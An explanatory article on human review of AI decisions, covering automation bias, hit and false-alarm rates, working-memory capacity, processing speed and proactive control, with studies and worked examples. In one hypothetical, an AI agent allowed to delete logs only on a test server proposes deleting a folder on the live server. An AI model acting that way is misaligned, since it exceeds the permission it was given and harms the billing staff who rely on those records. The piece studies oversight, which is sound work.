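# Working memory limits, constant stimulation and human review of AI decisions

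## Human review of automated decisions and how it is measured

Human oversight of an automated system means that a person is assigned to watch what the system proposes or does and to step in when it goes wrong. Hospitals use it with diagnostic software, employers use it with hiring tools, and European Union law requires it for AI systems classified as high-risk. Engineers and psychologists studied human oversight in aviation, nuclear power and factories for decades before today's AI systems existed. Much of the difficulty comes from the overseer's own limits. A person can keep only a few items active in working memory (the small store of information that someone works on for a few seconds), can attend to little at once, and becomes less reliable at spotting rare errors the longer they watch.

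Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, split the overseer's job into monitoring and intervening, and they consider oversight effective if it makes harms less likely or less severe. By this definition, someone who reads every output but prevents nothing has not provided effective oversight.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 teachers in Greece the following task or a close variant of it. A teacher sees a pupil's exercise on a screen, and a grading system proposes 5 out of 10. Next to the exercise is a list of its five answers, four marked correct and one marked wrong. The teacher has to read the proposal, understand what the grade is for, work out what the exercise deserves (8 out of 10), notice that 5 is too low, and then either type another number or let the 5 stand.

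Even for this small task, the teacher needs time to read the exercise. They also need the list of right and wrong answers, because without it a 5 looks as plausible as an 8. They need some attention left at the end of a pile of marking, and the authority to reject the grade. If the school's software saves the 5 whatever the teacher types, the teacher can't correct a mistake they notice.

The In-Mind magazine article *Human oversight of AI* illustrates the point about authority with an imaginary hospital where doctors review treatment plans from a tool named DocBot. If the doctors cannot change a plan, or cannot tell a bad plan from a good one, their review makes patients trust the plans more without making the plans better. The article also raises the question of how doctors who are right in 80% of cases could know when to overrule a DocBot that is right in 90%. A doctor who is less accurate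 overall can still help if DocBot makes mistakes on cases that the doctor finds easy.

Gaube and colleagues divide the requirements more finely. A cue that something is wrong must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. The overseer then needs permission and skill to act, and an action that will still work at that point. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar, includes a talk that lists fitting intentions as a requirement alongside control and knowledge. Reviewers may lack such intentions because some employers set productivity targets that reward quick acceptance, which gives them a reason not to check decisions.

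### In the loop and on the loop

The teacher is a human in the loop because the machine's grade takes effect only after a person acts on it. A human on the loop watches a machine that acts by itself, and can step in. An operator at the wheel of a self-driving test car, ready to brake, is on the loop. In a talk that Langer and colleagues summarise, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg also distinguishes approving output from monitoring with the possibility of intervening.

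If the reviewer is absent, decisions wait when the reviewer is in the loop but all go through when the reviewer is on the loop. However, a reviewer in the loop who clicks "approve" without reading also lets everything through, and leaves a record of approvals.

People use the term "human in the loop" loosely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies it to any system in which people give feedback, validate output, make decisions or label data. So a company's statement that it keeps a human in the loop is not very informative unless readers also know what happens when that person is unavailable.

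Lauber-Rönsberg lists other forms of oversight, including a stop button and a fresh examination by a person after someone contests a decision. The overseer may look at every output or only at samples. Gaube and colleagues also separate oversight by its timescale. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects one patient's report on the spot, a system designer watches many reports for a slow loss of accuracy, and a compliance officer can order the hospital to retrain the model. Some errors are visible only across many decisions, such as a hiring system rejecting one group too often.

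Automation bias, a failure that recurs in research on human review of automated decisions, is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation instead of checking for oneself. For example, a doctor might hear a heart murmur but record the heart as normal because the software classified it that way.

Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a machine that has been reliable. For example, a test driver in an automated car might glance at the road less and less after a month without incident.

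The two overlap, and a log showing that a wrong output went through is not enough to distinguish them. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, quote an older account of automation bias in which the machine's advice becomes "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information-seeking and processing". That wording covers both people who stop looking and people who look but defer to the machine.

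Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, contrasts automation bias, the tendency to favour the machine, with algorithm aversion, in which people prefer a human forecast even after seeing that the algorithm's is more accurate. He concludes that no general assessment of how reliable human overseers are is available.

The Greek teachers illustrate why, because they deferred more to an AI than to a colleague when the proposed grade was too low, but not detectably more when it was too high. Goulas and colleagues told some of them that the proposed grade of 5 came from an AI grader and others that it came from a colleague. When the exercise deserved an 8, the teachers' own grades were on average 1.59 points from the fair grade if they were told the 5 came from an AI, and 1.39 points if they were told it came from a colleague. (The regression estimate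 of the difference is larger, 0.30 points, or 22%.) When the exercise deserved a 2, the label made no detectable difference.

### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and sensitivity

Measuring a reviewer's skill requires at least two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer flags. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct decisions that the reviewer flags. Prevalence, the share of reviewed decisions that are wrong, describes the workload, not the reviewer's skill.

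These measures belong to signal detection theory, which took its modern form in the early 1950s as a way to study judgements made on noisy evidence. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed the theory as a framework for oversight, with errors in an AI's output as the signal. They also extend it to unfair outputs, but someone must first choose a standard of fairness, because hits can't be counted without one.

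In this theory, each decision gives the reviewer an impression, weak or strong, that it is wrong. Wrong decisions give stronger impressions on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap because some errors look fine and some correct decisions look odd. The reviewer picks a level and flags every decision whose impression is stronger than that. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two groups' average impressions. The criterion, c, is the level the reviewer picked, measured from the midpoint between those averages.

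Nobody can observe the impressions, but H and F are enough to work out both numbers:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share p into the point on a bell curve (a normal distribution) that has that share of the values below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the values lie below the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lie below the point one standard deviation up, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.05) is about −1.64. A reviewer who flags wrong and correct decisions equally often has a d′ of 0. A positive c means that the reviewer demands a lot of evidence before flagging.

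Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 decisions, of which 10 are wrong (a prevalence of 1%), with a hit rate (H) of 0.70 and a false-alarm rate (F) of 0.05. The reviewer catches 7 of the wrong decisions and misses 3. They also flag 5% of the 990 correct ones, which is about 50. Of the roughly 57 flagged decisions, 7 are wrong, or about one in eight. Since z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.05) is −1.64, d′ is about 2.2 and c is about 0.56.

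The reviewer is fairly good, but seven in eight of their flags are mistaken because correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1. At that ratio, even a small false-alarm rate can produce more mistaken flags than a high hit rate produces correct ones. If 100 in every 1,000 decisions were wrong instead of 10, about 61% of the flags from an equally skilled reviewer would be right.

Now let the reviewer become stricter or looser about evidence while d′ stays at 2.2:

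| Evidence the reviewer demands | c | H | F | Wrong decisions caught, of 10 | Correct decisions flagged, of 990 | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less | 0.06 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 8 or 9 | about 125 | 1 in 16 |
| As in the example | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 7 | about 50 | 1 in 8 |
| More | 1.06 | 0.51 | 0.016 | 5 | about 16 | 1 in 4 |

When a reviewer requires stronger evidence before flagging a decision, both rates fall. The reviewer raises fewer needless flags but misses more errors, and is no better or worse at telling wrong decisions from right ones. A manager who complains about needless flags may get this result, shown in the bottom row, and mistake it for an improvement.

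Which row is best depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) derives the best criterion from the prevalence of the signal, d′, and the relative harms and benefits of each outcome. In the example, if a missed error and a needless flag are equally harmful, the best reviewer at 1% prevalence flags almost nothing and catches only one or two errors in ten. The criterion used in the example makes sense only if a miss is about thirty times as harmful as a needless flag. People who ask reviewers to be vigilant about rare errors implicitly assume a ratio of this kind but seldom state it.

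The number of final errors also depends on what happens after a flag. If each flag sends the decision to someone who resolves it correctly, the 1,000 decisions end with 3 errors, down from 10. If each flag reverses the decision, they end with about 52, because the reviewer has wrongly reversed about 50 correct ones. Schlicker and colleagues suggest two tests of success: the person and the machine together do better than the machine alone, or no worse than the person alone. The reviewer whose flags reverse decisions fails the first test, despite a d′ above 2.

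### Why an approval rate is not enough

The share of decisions a reviewer approves depends on the machine's error rate, the reviewer's skill and the reviewer's readiness to flag, and nobody can tell from the approval rate alone how much each contributes. The reviewer in the example approves 94% of the machine's decisions. Someone who flags every eighteenth decision without reading any of them would also approve about 94%, but would catch at most one of the 10 errors on a typical day. A perfect reviewer would have the same approval rate with a worse machine, one that is wrong about 6% of the time.

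The share of correct judgements is not a much better measure. If 10 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, a reviewer who approves everything is right 990 times. A reviewer who catches 7 of the errors but also rejects about 50 correct decisions is right only about 947 times.

*Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) gives a parallel example from memory research. A person studies 25 faces, then sees the same 25 again and says whether they recognize each one. Someone with a superb memory would score 100%, but so would an amnesiac who says yes to every face. Mixing in 25 new faces would tell the two apart. Similarly, a test of people who review a machine's decisions should include both correct and wrong decisions, and the tester must know which are which.

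The teacher experiment meets half of that requirement. Goulas and colleagues planted an error in every exercise, so they could measure how far teachers corrected it. But because no teacher saw a correct proposed grade, they could not measure a false-alarm rate. A teacher who raises every machine grade on principle would look careful in the version where the proposed grade was too low.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, did test both kinds of case. Their 290 participants looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present, some without help and some with advice from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say a theme was present, a shift of 0.19 to 0.34 in the criterion c. People who got help exploring the evidence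 but no recommendation stayed close to the unaided group. An evaluation that measured only accuracy would have missed the shift. Because a "hit" in this study is a correctly spotted theme, the result shows how advice changes the amount of evidence people require but not how often they catch an AI's mistakes. Each participant also judged only 20 puzzles.

Small samples are a common problem because real errors are often rare. Catching 7 of 10 errors is compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. If the reviewer catches all 10, d′ has no finite value, because no finite point on the bell curve has the whole area below it. Wixted suggests subtracting half a case, which makes the rate 0.95, but prefers using more test items. Planting more errors provides those items but also raises the prevalence of errors, and a reviewer who sees errors often may adopt a looser criterion than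 in routine work. The test could then overstate the reviewer's routine hit rate.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, by Langer, Lazar and Baum, describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may not work, and experiments with real overseers, which take a lot of resources in each new setting. A checklist can establish that the reviewer has training and a stop button, but it gives no estimate of H or F.

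## Memory span and change detection: how much a person can hold and process

Even a careful reviewer can miss an error, partly because checking a decision means comparing several facts, and working memory holds very few at a time. Hit rates and false-alarm rates measure how well a reviewer catches errors, but they don't explain why the reviewer misses one.

Psychologists have long measured this limit with the memory span. A person hears a list of digits, letters or words and immediately repeats it in the same order, and their span is the longest list they usually get right. In a different test, called absolute judgement, the person hears one tone and says which of several tones it was, without hearing another for comparison.

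In 1956 the psychologist George Miller compared tests of absolute judgement, in which people could tell apart about six or seven categories, with tests of memory span, in which they could repeat about as many chunks. A chunk is a group of elements that long-term knowledge binds into one unit, such as the letters IBM for someone who knows the company. According to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (Morra, Patella and Muscella, 2024), Miller only asked, cautiously, whether the similarity was more than a coincidence.

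The amounts of information involved give a reason to doubt that the two sevens have a common cause. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so a choice among n equally likely options carries log₂ n bits. Naming one of seven tones takes about 2.8 bits. A random digit is one of ten and carries 3.3 bits, so repeating seven takes about 23. Seven words drawn at random from a list of 1,000 would carry about 70. If working memory had a fixed capacity in bits, someone who can repeat seven digits could repeat only two such words, but people can repeat more.

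Soni and Frank (2025), in *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity*, note that Miller himself allowed the limit of seven to vary with how much information the material carries. *Artificial Stupidity*, an article on making machines match human limits, still repeats the simpler claim that the mind holds "about 7 ± 2 concepts".

### From seven chunks to four, or three

In 2001 Nelson Cowan reviewed experiments with verbal and non-verbal material, both heard and seen, and concluded that adults hold about four chunks on average, not seven. On his account, people score higher by silently repeating the list and grouping neighbouring items into new chunks, so someone who recalls seven digits may be holding three groups.

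To test this, experimenters stop people from rehearsing, usually by having them repeat an irrelevant word. Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan describe one such experiment, by Chen and Cowan, in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* (2026). People recalled about three chunks whatever the length of the list. The number was the same whether a chunk was a single word or a pair of words learned beforehand, so people who had learned the pairs recalled about twice as many words.

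When people could rehearse, the result depended on the scoring. When Chen and Cowan scored for exact order, people recalled lists of eight single words and lists of four learned pairs about equally well, as if the limit were eight words. When order was ignored, they recalled lists of six single words and lists of six learned pairs about equally well, as if the limit were six chunks. "Three or four chunks" therefore describes what people hold without rehearsal, and the number may be higher in an ordinary task.

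The change-detection task leaves people little time to rehearse or regroup the items. A person briefly sees several coloured squares, then a blank screen, then the squares again with one of them marked. The person has to say whether the marked square has changed colour. A hit means reporting a real change, and a false alarm means reporting a change that did not happen.

Suppose the person holds K of the N squares in working memory. The marked square is one of these with probability K/N, and then the answer is right. Otherwise the person guesses, and says "changed" with some probability g. That gives:

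H = K/N + (1 − K/N)g

F = (1 − K/N)g

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the guessing term and leaves K = N(H − F). With 8 squares, a hit rate of 0.70 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20, K = 8 × 0.50 = 4. The person holds half the squares in memory and, when guessing about the other half, says "changed" 40% of the time.

K can't be larger than N, so someone who is perfect with four squares could still be able to hold six. To measure a person's limit, the experimenter has to use arrays that are too large for that person to hold. Morra and colleagues also note that the formula gives a negative capacity if false alarms outnumber hits, and that it assumes people never lose attention. A person who holds four squares but misses one array in ten entirely would get a K of 3.6. A newer method by Morey estimates such lapses separately.

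Average estimates from young adults often fall between 3 and 4, but Morra and colleagues also cite averages of 4.9, 5.14 and 5.77. Another research tradition, begun by Juan Pascual-Leone, puts the limit near seven. In its main task, people first learn nine pairs, each linking a visual feature, such as red or square, to a key. They then see a figure that combines two to eight of these features, often for five seconds, and press the key for each feature they saw. Cowan objected that five seconds gives people time to rehearse and chunk, while Pascual-Leone argued that Cowan counted only the things remembered and left out the attention needed to follow the task's procedure.

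Morra and colleagues found some support for both men. When they showed the coloured squares for 5 seconds instead of 120 milliseconds, K went up, which suggests that people used the extra time to recode what they saw. The average on the keys task was also about one unit higher than on the brief version of the squares task. They suppose that comparing the squares uses one unit, though this is an interpretation of a gap between two averages. If it is right, a reviewer who has to keep an unfamiliar checking rule in mind has about one unit less for the case itself.

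### What goes wrong when the list is too long

Psychologists also disagree about what happens to items beyond the limit. In the slots theory, working memory has a fixed number of places. A person remembers the items in those places clearly and has to guess about the rest, which are lost. In the resource theory, working memory can hold any number of items, but they share a limited supply of precision, so each added item makes the memory of the others less precise.

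The formula for K assumes the slot theory, because it treats every square as either held or lost. The rates in the example fit equally well with a d′ of about 1.4, where people have weak or strong evidence about every square. A single pair of rates can't show which description is right, so researchers use a task with finer answers. People see several bars, each with its own colour and tilt, and then a grey bar with one of those tilts. They mark the colour that bar had on a continuous colour wheel. Under the slot theory, the errors should be a mixture of near misses and answers scattered around the whole wheel, while under the resource theory they should spread more widely around the true colour as the number of bars grows. In practice, a very vague memory looks much like a guess, which has helped to keep the dispute going.

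Soni and Frank describe a compromise in which a person has separate places in memory but can merge similar items within one of them. Two blues become a single average blue, which loses some precision but frees a place for pink. They built this into a computer model of two brain regions, the prefrontal cortex and the basal ganglia. The model learned from rewards when to merge colours, and it did better than versions that could not merge, even those with more places than colours to remember. A model without merging had to learn what to put in each place and where to find it again, and more places made that harder. This is evidence that merging is a good strategy for a network of this design. Soni and Frank also cite earlier experiments in which people adjusted how much they merged according to feedback.

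The slot and shared-resource theories predict different mistakes by someone checking a machine's decisions. Suppose the correct payment is £4,000. Under the slot theory, a reviewer who had lost that figure from memory would have no idea whether it was £4,000 or £9,000. If memory is a shared resource, the reviewer would remember the amount only roughly, and so would notice a payment of £9,000 but might miss one of £4,300.

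A third kind of mistake is to remember every item but mix up which ones go together. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, tested whether working memory is limited in how many of these links it can hold. In each of two experiments, 20 students in Zurich saw lists of two, four, six or eight words. The words appeared one per second, each in its own frame in a row across the screen. One second after the last word, a question mark appeared in one of the frames, and in most trials the student had to pick the word that had been there. The options included the right word and, depending on the trial, other words from the list, new words or both.

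A student who remembers which words were on the list, but not where, can rule out the new words but has to guess among the rest. Oberauer calls the link between a word and its position a binding. Nearly all of the extra errors on longer lists came from choosing another word on the list. Students seldom chose a new word. The pattern was weaker but still held in the second experiment, which reused the same 16 words, so the "new" words were familiar from earlier lists.

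The result also affects how to calculate capacity. Suppose a student sees eight words, then gets four list words and four new ones as options, and picks the right one 60% of the time. If students who have forgotten the answer guess among all eight options, the estimated capacity is 4.3. If they still know which four options were on the list and guess among those, it is 3.7. Oberauer found that the second assumption gave more consistent estimates across his conditions, and he concludes that the limit applies to bindings, not items.

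Oberauer acknowledges a gap in his conclusion. The students may have recognized the list words from long-term memory, so working memory could still have a limit on items that his task did not expose. Item errors also increase with load in other tasks. In ordinary recall, for example, people leave words out or add words that were not on the list. Oberauer thinks these errors also start with weak bindings, because words that memory can't separate by position blend together. That is plausible, but his two experiments did not test it. They do show that people can know every word in a short list and still put the words in the wrong positions.

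### Chunks and expertise

People get around the limit mainly by chunking. Someone who knows the abbreviations CIA and IBM has two things to remember when reading the letters CIAIBM, while someone who knows neither has six. If the same letters are reordered as MBCIIA, everyone has six.

Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan explain this with pointers, a term from computer science for a stored address. On their account, working memory keeps one pointer for each chunk, while the chunk's content stays in long-term memory. To recall the letters, the person has to unpack the chunk and may then need a pointer for each letter. They cite evidence that people take longer to retrieve a chunk of several items than a single item.

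This explains why expertise raises the effective limit only for familiar patterns. An experienced database engineer may hold "back up, migrate, verify, switch over" as one chunk because long-term memory already contains the sequence, but the number of pointers has not grown. If the steps come in an unfamiliar order, the engineer has no stored chunk to point to and needs a pointer for each step, as a beginner does.

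Chunks made on the spot can lose detail. Soni and Frank give the example of a shopper who remembers "dairy, bread and fruit" instead of milk, cheese, bread, oranges and bananas. The shorter list is easier to remember, but the shopper can't tell from it whether to buy oranges or apples. An engineer who remembers a plan as "the usual migration" may also miss that it has no backup step.

### Choosing takes time, and choices queue

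Reviewers are also limited in speed. In 1952 the psychologist William Hick timed people as they responded to one of several possible signals. As *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* recounts, reaction time rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of choices:

reaction time = a + b log₂ n

Here n is the number of equally likely choices, a is the time spent on everything but choosing (seeing the signal, moving the finger), and b is the time per bit. At about 5 bits per second, a typical rate for such experiments, b is 0.2 seconds, so doubling the number of choices, from two to four or from four to eight, adds 0.2 seconds. If some choices are likelier than others, the average information per signal replaces log₂ n, so people respond faster on average when they can mostly predict what is coming.

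When a person has to respond to two signals that arrive close together, the second response is delayed. This delay is called the psychological refractory period. The usual explanation is a central bottleneck, meaning that people can see one thing while deciding about another but can make only one decision at a time. If, for example, seeing a signal takes 0.1 seconds, choosing a response takes 0.2 and moving takes 0.1, a person responds to a single signal after 0.4 seconds. If a second signal arrives 0.1 seconds after the first, the person has seen it at 0.2 seconds but is still choosing the first response until 0.3. The second choice therefore starts 0.1 seconds late, and the response comes 0.5 seconds after the second signal. If the second signal arrives 0.2 seconds after the first, there is no delay.

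Two choices processed at the same time could slow each other down and produce the same delay, so the delay alone doesn't prove that people process choices strictly one at a time. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, still regard central processing as strictly serial. They point out that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, although following several lines at once would give them a great advantage. A delay of a fraction of a second hardly matters to someone reviewing written plans. The need to think through two plans separately, even when they are open side by side, matters more.

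### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister estimate that people take in information and act on it at about 10 bits per second. Their main example is a very fast typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words per minute, which is 10 characters per second at 5 characters per word.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that each character of English adds only about 1 bit, because the language is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter. At 10 characters per second, a typist therefore produces about 10 bits per second, rather than the 50 that result from counting 5 bits for each keystroke on a 32-key keyboard. Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when they have to copy random characters. In The Transmitter's interview *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister explains the result by saying that the typist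 could produce any of about 1,000 (roughly 2¹⁰) different strings of letters in the next second.

Slow fingers might be the limit, so Zheng and Meister also looked at feats in which people take in the information before they move. One champion studied a Rubik's cube for about 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the champion took in about 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion took in the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits per second, and later recalled it. Another memorized 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, or about 5 bits per second.

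Their full table runs from about 5 to about 50 bits per second. Reading English is listed at 28 to 45, speaking at 39 and recognizing objects at 30 to 50, so "10" is a rough order of magnitude. The typist is also far from typical. The New York Times (2024) reports that 168,000 volunteers in a Finnish typing study averaged 51 words per minute, which is about 4 bits per second by the same count. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) varied how uncertain a stimulus was and how long people saw it. From the errors people made, they estimated in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* that people can select and prioritize information at about 3 to 4 bits per second.

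Zheng and Meister find the contrast with the senses puzzling. They estimate that the light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, over 100 million times what the typist uses.

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip. He told The New York Times that including them would make the rate vastly higher. Zheng and Meister count only differences that matter to the task, and treat the force of each keystroke as noise, but small corrections of balance do matter for staying upright. Sauerbrei accepted the estimate for conscious tasks and called the argument "pretty airtight". Reviewing a decision is a conscious task, so his objection does little to raise the estimate for reviewers.

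### One step of an agent's plan

Suppose a company has asked an AI agent to free up space on its test server. The agent now proposes to delete a folder called old-logs, and a person has to approve or reject this one step. To judge it, the person needs to connect at least five things:

| What the reviewer needs | In the example | What a screen could show |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | Free up space on the test server | The original request, word for word |
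| The permission given | Delete log files older than 30 days, on the test server only | The permission together with its limits |
| Earlier steps | The agent listed some folders, then connected to a second server | A log that the software records automatically |
| The present state | The agent is connected to the live server | The server and folder, checked at that moment |
| The likely effect | The live server loses records that the billing staff use | A trial run that lists the files without deleting them |

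The step is wrong because the permission belongs to one server and the agent is on another. A reviewer could remember the permission, the folder and both servers and still approve the step. The students Oberauer tested made this type of error as their lists grew. But they were remembering unrelated words, so a reviewer who knows the company's servers well may do better.

The number of chunks in the five rows depends on the reader. The person who wrote the request may hold the goal and the permission as one chunk, while a newcomer may need three chunks for the permission alone (log files, 30 days, test server). Still, a single step could plausibly use up a capacity of three or four chunks.

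A screen can show most of the information in the first four rows, so the reviewer can reread it after an interruption instead of reconstructing it from memory. The arrangement matters because a bare list of approved folders would mainly help people remember items, which Oberauer's students did well anyway. A line reading "Permission: test server. Now connected to: live server" shows the binding itself. If the permission is three pages up, the reviewer has to hold it in working memory while scrolling back down. If the agent writes its own account of where it is connected, the same mistake could appear in both the step and the account.

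The likely effect is harder to display. A trial run can list 4,000 files, but the screen can't show that the billing staff need them unless someone has recorded it. Otherwise, the reviewer has to know this already or know whom to ask.

At 10 bits per second, the number of reviews a person can do in an hour depends almost entirely on which bits one counts. Suppose a reviewer reads a 500-word plan and clicks "approve" or "reject". The click carries at most 1 bit, which would allow 36,000 reviews an hour. If 99% of plans deserve approval, a perfect reviewer's click carries only about 0.08 bits on average, and the figure rises to roughly 450,000. If one counts the text instead, at 1 bit per character, the plan contains 2,500 bits and the reviewer can do 14 reviews an hour, or 40 to 65 if one replaces 10 bits per second with Zheng and Meister's own rates for reading.

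Even the lower figures account only for reading the words. Bits measure how far a person narrows down a known set of possibilities, such as the next letter or the arrangement of a cube. A reviewer often has to work out what the possibilities are, including effects that the plan never mentions. "Delete the folder old-logs" is 26 characters long, or about 26 bits by the typist's count, which is less than three seconds' worth of processing. The review could take half an hour if the reviewer first has to phone the billing office about the folder.

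## Interruption and overload: when people stop planning and only react

A reviewer who stops to phone the billing office has to return to the plan afterwards and remember what it was for. People often complain that constant stimulation from phones, chat messages and busy dashboards makes this kind of work impossible, leaving them only reacting to whatever comes next. This complaint combines the idea that load and interruption change how people process information while they last with the idea that years of heavy media use have lasting effects. Experiments support parts of the idea about temporary effects, but the evidence for lasting ones is much weaker.

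Much of the research on temporary effects uses psychologist Todd Braver's "dual mechanisms of control" framework, in which "control" means using a goal to guide what one notices and does. In proactive control, a person keeps the goal active in advance, while in reactive control, the person recalls it only after an event calls for it. *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks* describes proactive control as preparatory and reactive control as just-in-time.

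In the example of the agent that had permission to delete old log files on the test server only, a proactive reviewer keeps that limit in mind while reading each step. A reactive reviewer knows the limit just as well but reads the steps without holding it in mind, and thinks of it when a warning appears.

### The AX-CPT, trial by trial

The standard test of the two modes is the AX-CPT, a version of an older attention test called the continuous performance test. In one version, used in *Inducing Proactive Control Shifts in the AX-CPT* (Gonthier, Macnamara and colleagues, 2016), a letter called the cue appears for one second. The screen then stays blank for four seconds before another letter, the probe, appears for half a second. The person has to respond as quickly as possible, pressing the "target" button if the cue was A and the probe is X, and the "non-target" button for any other pair.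 Researchers write B for any cue other than A, and Y for any probe other than X.

| Trial | Share of trials | Right button | Someone who prepares during the wait | Someone who waits for the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then X | 40% | Target | Has "target" ready | Sees X, recalls the A |
| A, then Y | 10% | Non-target | Has "target" ready and may press it by mistake | Sees that the letter isn't X |
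| B, then X | 10% | Non-target | Has "non-target" ready, so the X hardly matters | Sees X and may press "target" before recalling the cue |
| B, then Y | 40% | Non-target | Has "non-target" ready | Sees that the letter isn't X |

Errors on AY trials point to proactive control. After an A, the next letter is X four times in five, so people who prepare get "target" ready and are more likely to press it by mistake when a Y appears. Errors on BX trials point to reactive control. An X calls for "target" four times in five, so people develop a habit of pressing "target" when they see one, and those who didn't use the B to prepare are more likely to press it by mistake.

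To compare the two, researchers compute an index:

proactive behavioural index = (AY − BX) / (AY + BX)

Someone who makes errors on 14% of AY trials and 4% of BX trials scores 0.10/0.18, or about 0.56. A score above zero indicates mostly proactive control, and a score below zero mostly reactive control. The index can also be calculated from response times. Another measure, d′, counts correct "target" presses on AX trials as hits and mistaken ones on BX trials as false alarms. It measures how well a person uses the cue to tell a real target from a lookalike.

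A rise in BX errors alone is weak evidence of reactive control, because a confused person makes more errors of every kind. The evidence is stronger if AY errors fall, or at least don't rise, at the same time. BY trials are a useful check for general confusion, because neither letter is associated with the "target" response.

### People prepare when preparing pays

Gonthier and colleagues tried to push healthy young adults in both directions, in three experiments with 76, 92 and 33 students:

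| Experiment | Condition | Errors on AY trials | Errors on BX trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (76 students) | Before training | 13.6% | 4.5% |
| | After training | 20.8% | 4.4% |
| 2 (92 students) | Ordinary task | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| | With trials that required no response | 7.8% | 20.1% |
| 3 (33 students) | With trials that required no response | 8.1% | 20.3% |
| | The same, after training | 27.8% | 13.3% |

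During training, the experimenters told students that an X was very likely after an A, asked them to get the likely response ready during the wait, and had them practise. In the first experiment, the students then made more AY errors, as one would expect from people who prepare more. BX errors did not change, but about half the students had made none before training, so there was little room for improvement. The students responded 36 milliseconds faster than before on BX trials and 17 milliseconds faster on AY trials.

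The second experiment made preparation less useful. For every 100 ordinary trials, it added 24 in which the probe was a digit and the student had to press nothing, half after an A and half after a B. The correct response was now "target" after 65% of A cues, down from 80%, and "non-target" after 81% of B cues, down from 100%. BX errors more than tripled. AY errors fell slightly, but the drop could be due to chance. The students relied less on preparation because the cue predicted the correct response less reliably, not because they were overloaded with messages or given a second task.

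When the third experiment added training to this harder version, BX errors fell but AY errors more than tripled, and students pressed a button about twice as often on trials where they should have pressed nothing. On average, students made about 15 errors in 192 trials before training and 24 after it. They were generally faster after training, but planning ahead made them less accurate overall.

Students always did the trained session second, so practice could explain some of the change. In the first experiment, however, Gonthier and colleagues found no drift towards proactive control before the training began.

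### A full memory leaves less room for preparation

If preparation means keeping a goal active, it should suffer when working memory is holding other things. Ortells, De Fockert and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Expectancy-Based Strategic Processes Are Influenced by Spatial Working Memory Load*. Students saw the word RED or GREEN and, about a second later, a red or green patch whose colour they had to report. The patch was the other colour on 80% of trials, and the students knew this, so a student who saw RED should prepare to answer "green".

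Meanwhile, the students had to remember something unrelated. In the second experiment, 40 students had to remember the positions of four dots in a grid. When the dots formed a straight line, which is easy to remember, the students used the strategy and answered 21 milliseconds faster if the patch had the opposite colour to the word. When the dots were scattered, the same students answered 27 milliseconds slower on those trials. Without preparation, reading RED made it easier to answer "red", as in the ordinary Stroop effect, where a colour word interferes with naming a different colour.

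The first experiment, in which 44 students remembered the directions of four arrows, gave a less clear result. When the arrows pointed in different directions, students were 44 milliseconds slower if the colours differed. With four identical arrows there was no reliable difference, because only students with a larger working memory capacity gained from the strategy. The second experiment did not clearly show this dependence on capacity. Students with more capacity again gained more under low load, but the test of whether capacity changed the effect of load was not significant.

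A task's own rules can also fill working memory. *Task context load induces reactive cognitive control* (Mäki-Marttunen, Hagen and Espeseth, 2019) reports an online AX-CPT with 149 people. Depending on the group, a target pair could begin only with A or with any of three or five letters. The five-letter group made more errors on BX trials than on AY trials, while the one-letter group showed no such difference. But the five-letter group also made more errors than the one-letter group on AX and BY trials, so part of the effect came from the task being harder.

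A follow-up with 31 people in a brain scanner gives cleaner evidence. Each person did an easy and a hard version of the task, and in the hard version accuracy fell significantly only on BX trials. When people had more cues to remember, activity in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region that helps maintain goals, was lower when a B cue appeared and higher when the probe followed. We would expect this pattern if people were looking up the rule later. Load did not affect response times in either experiment.

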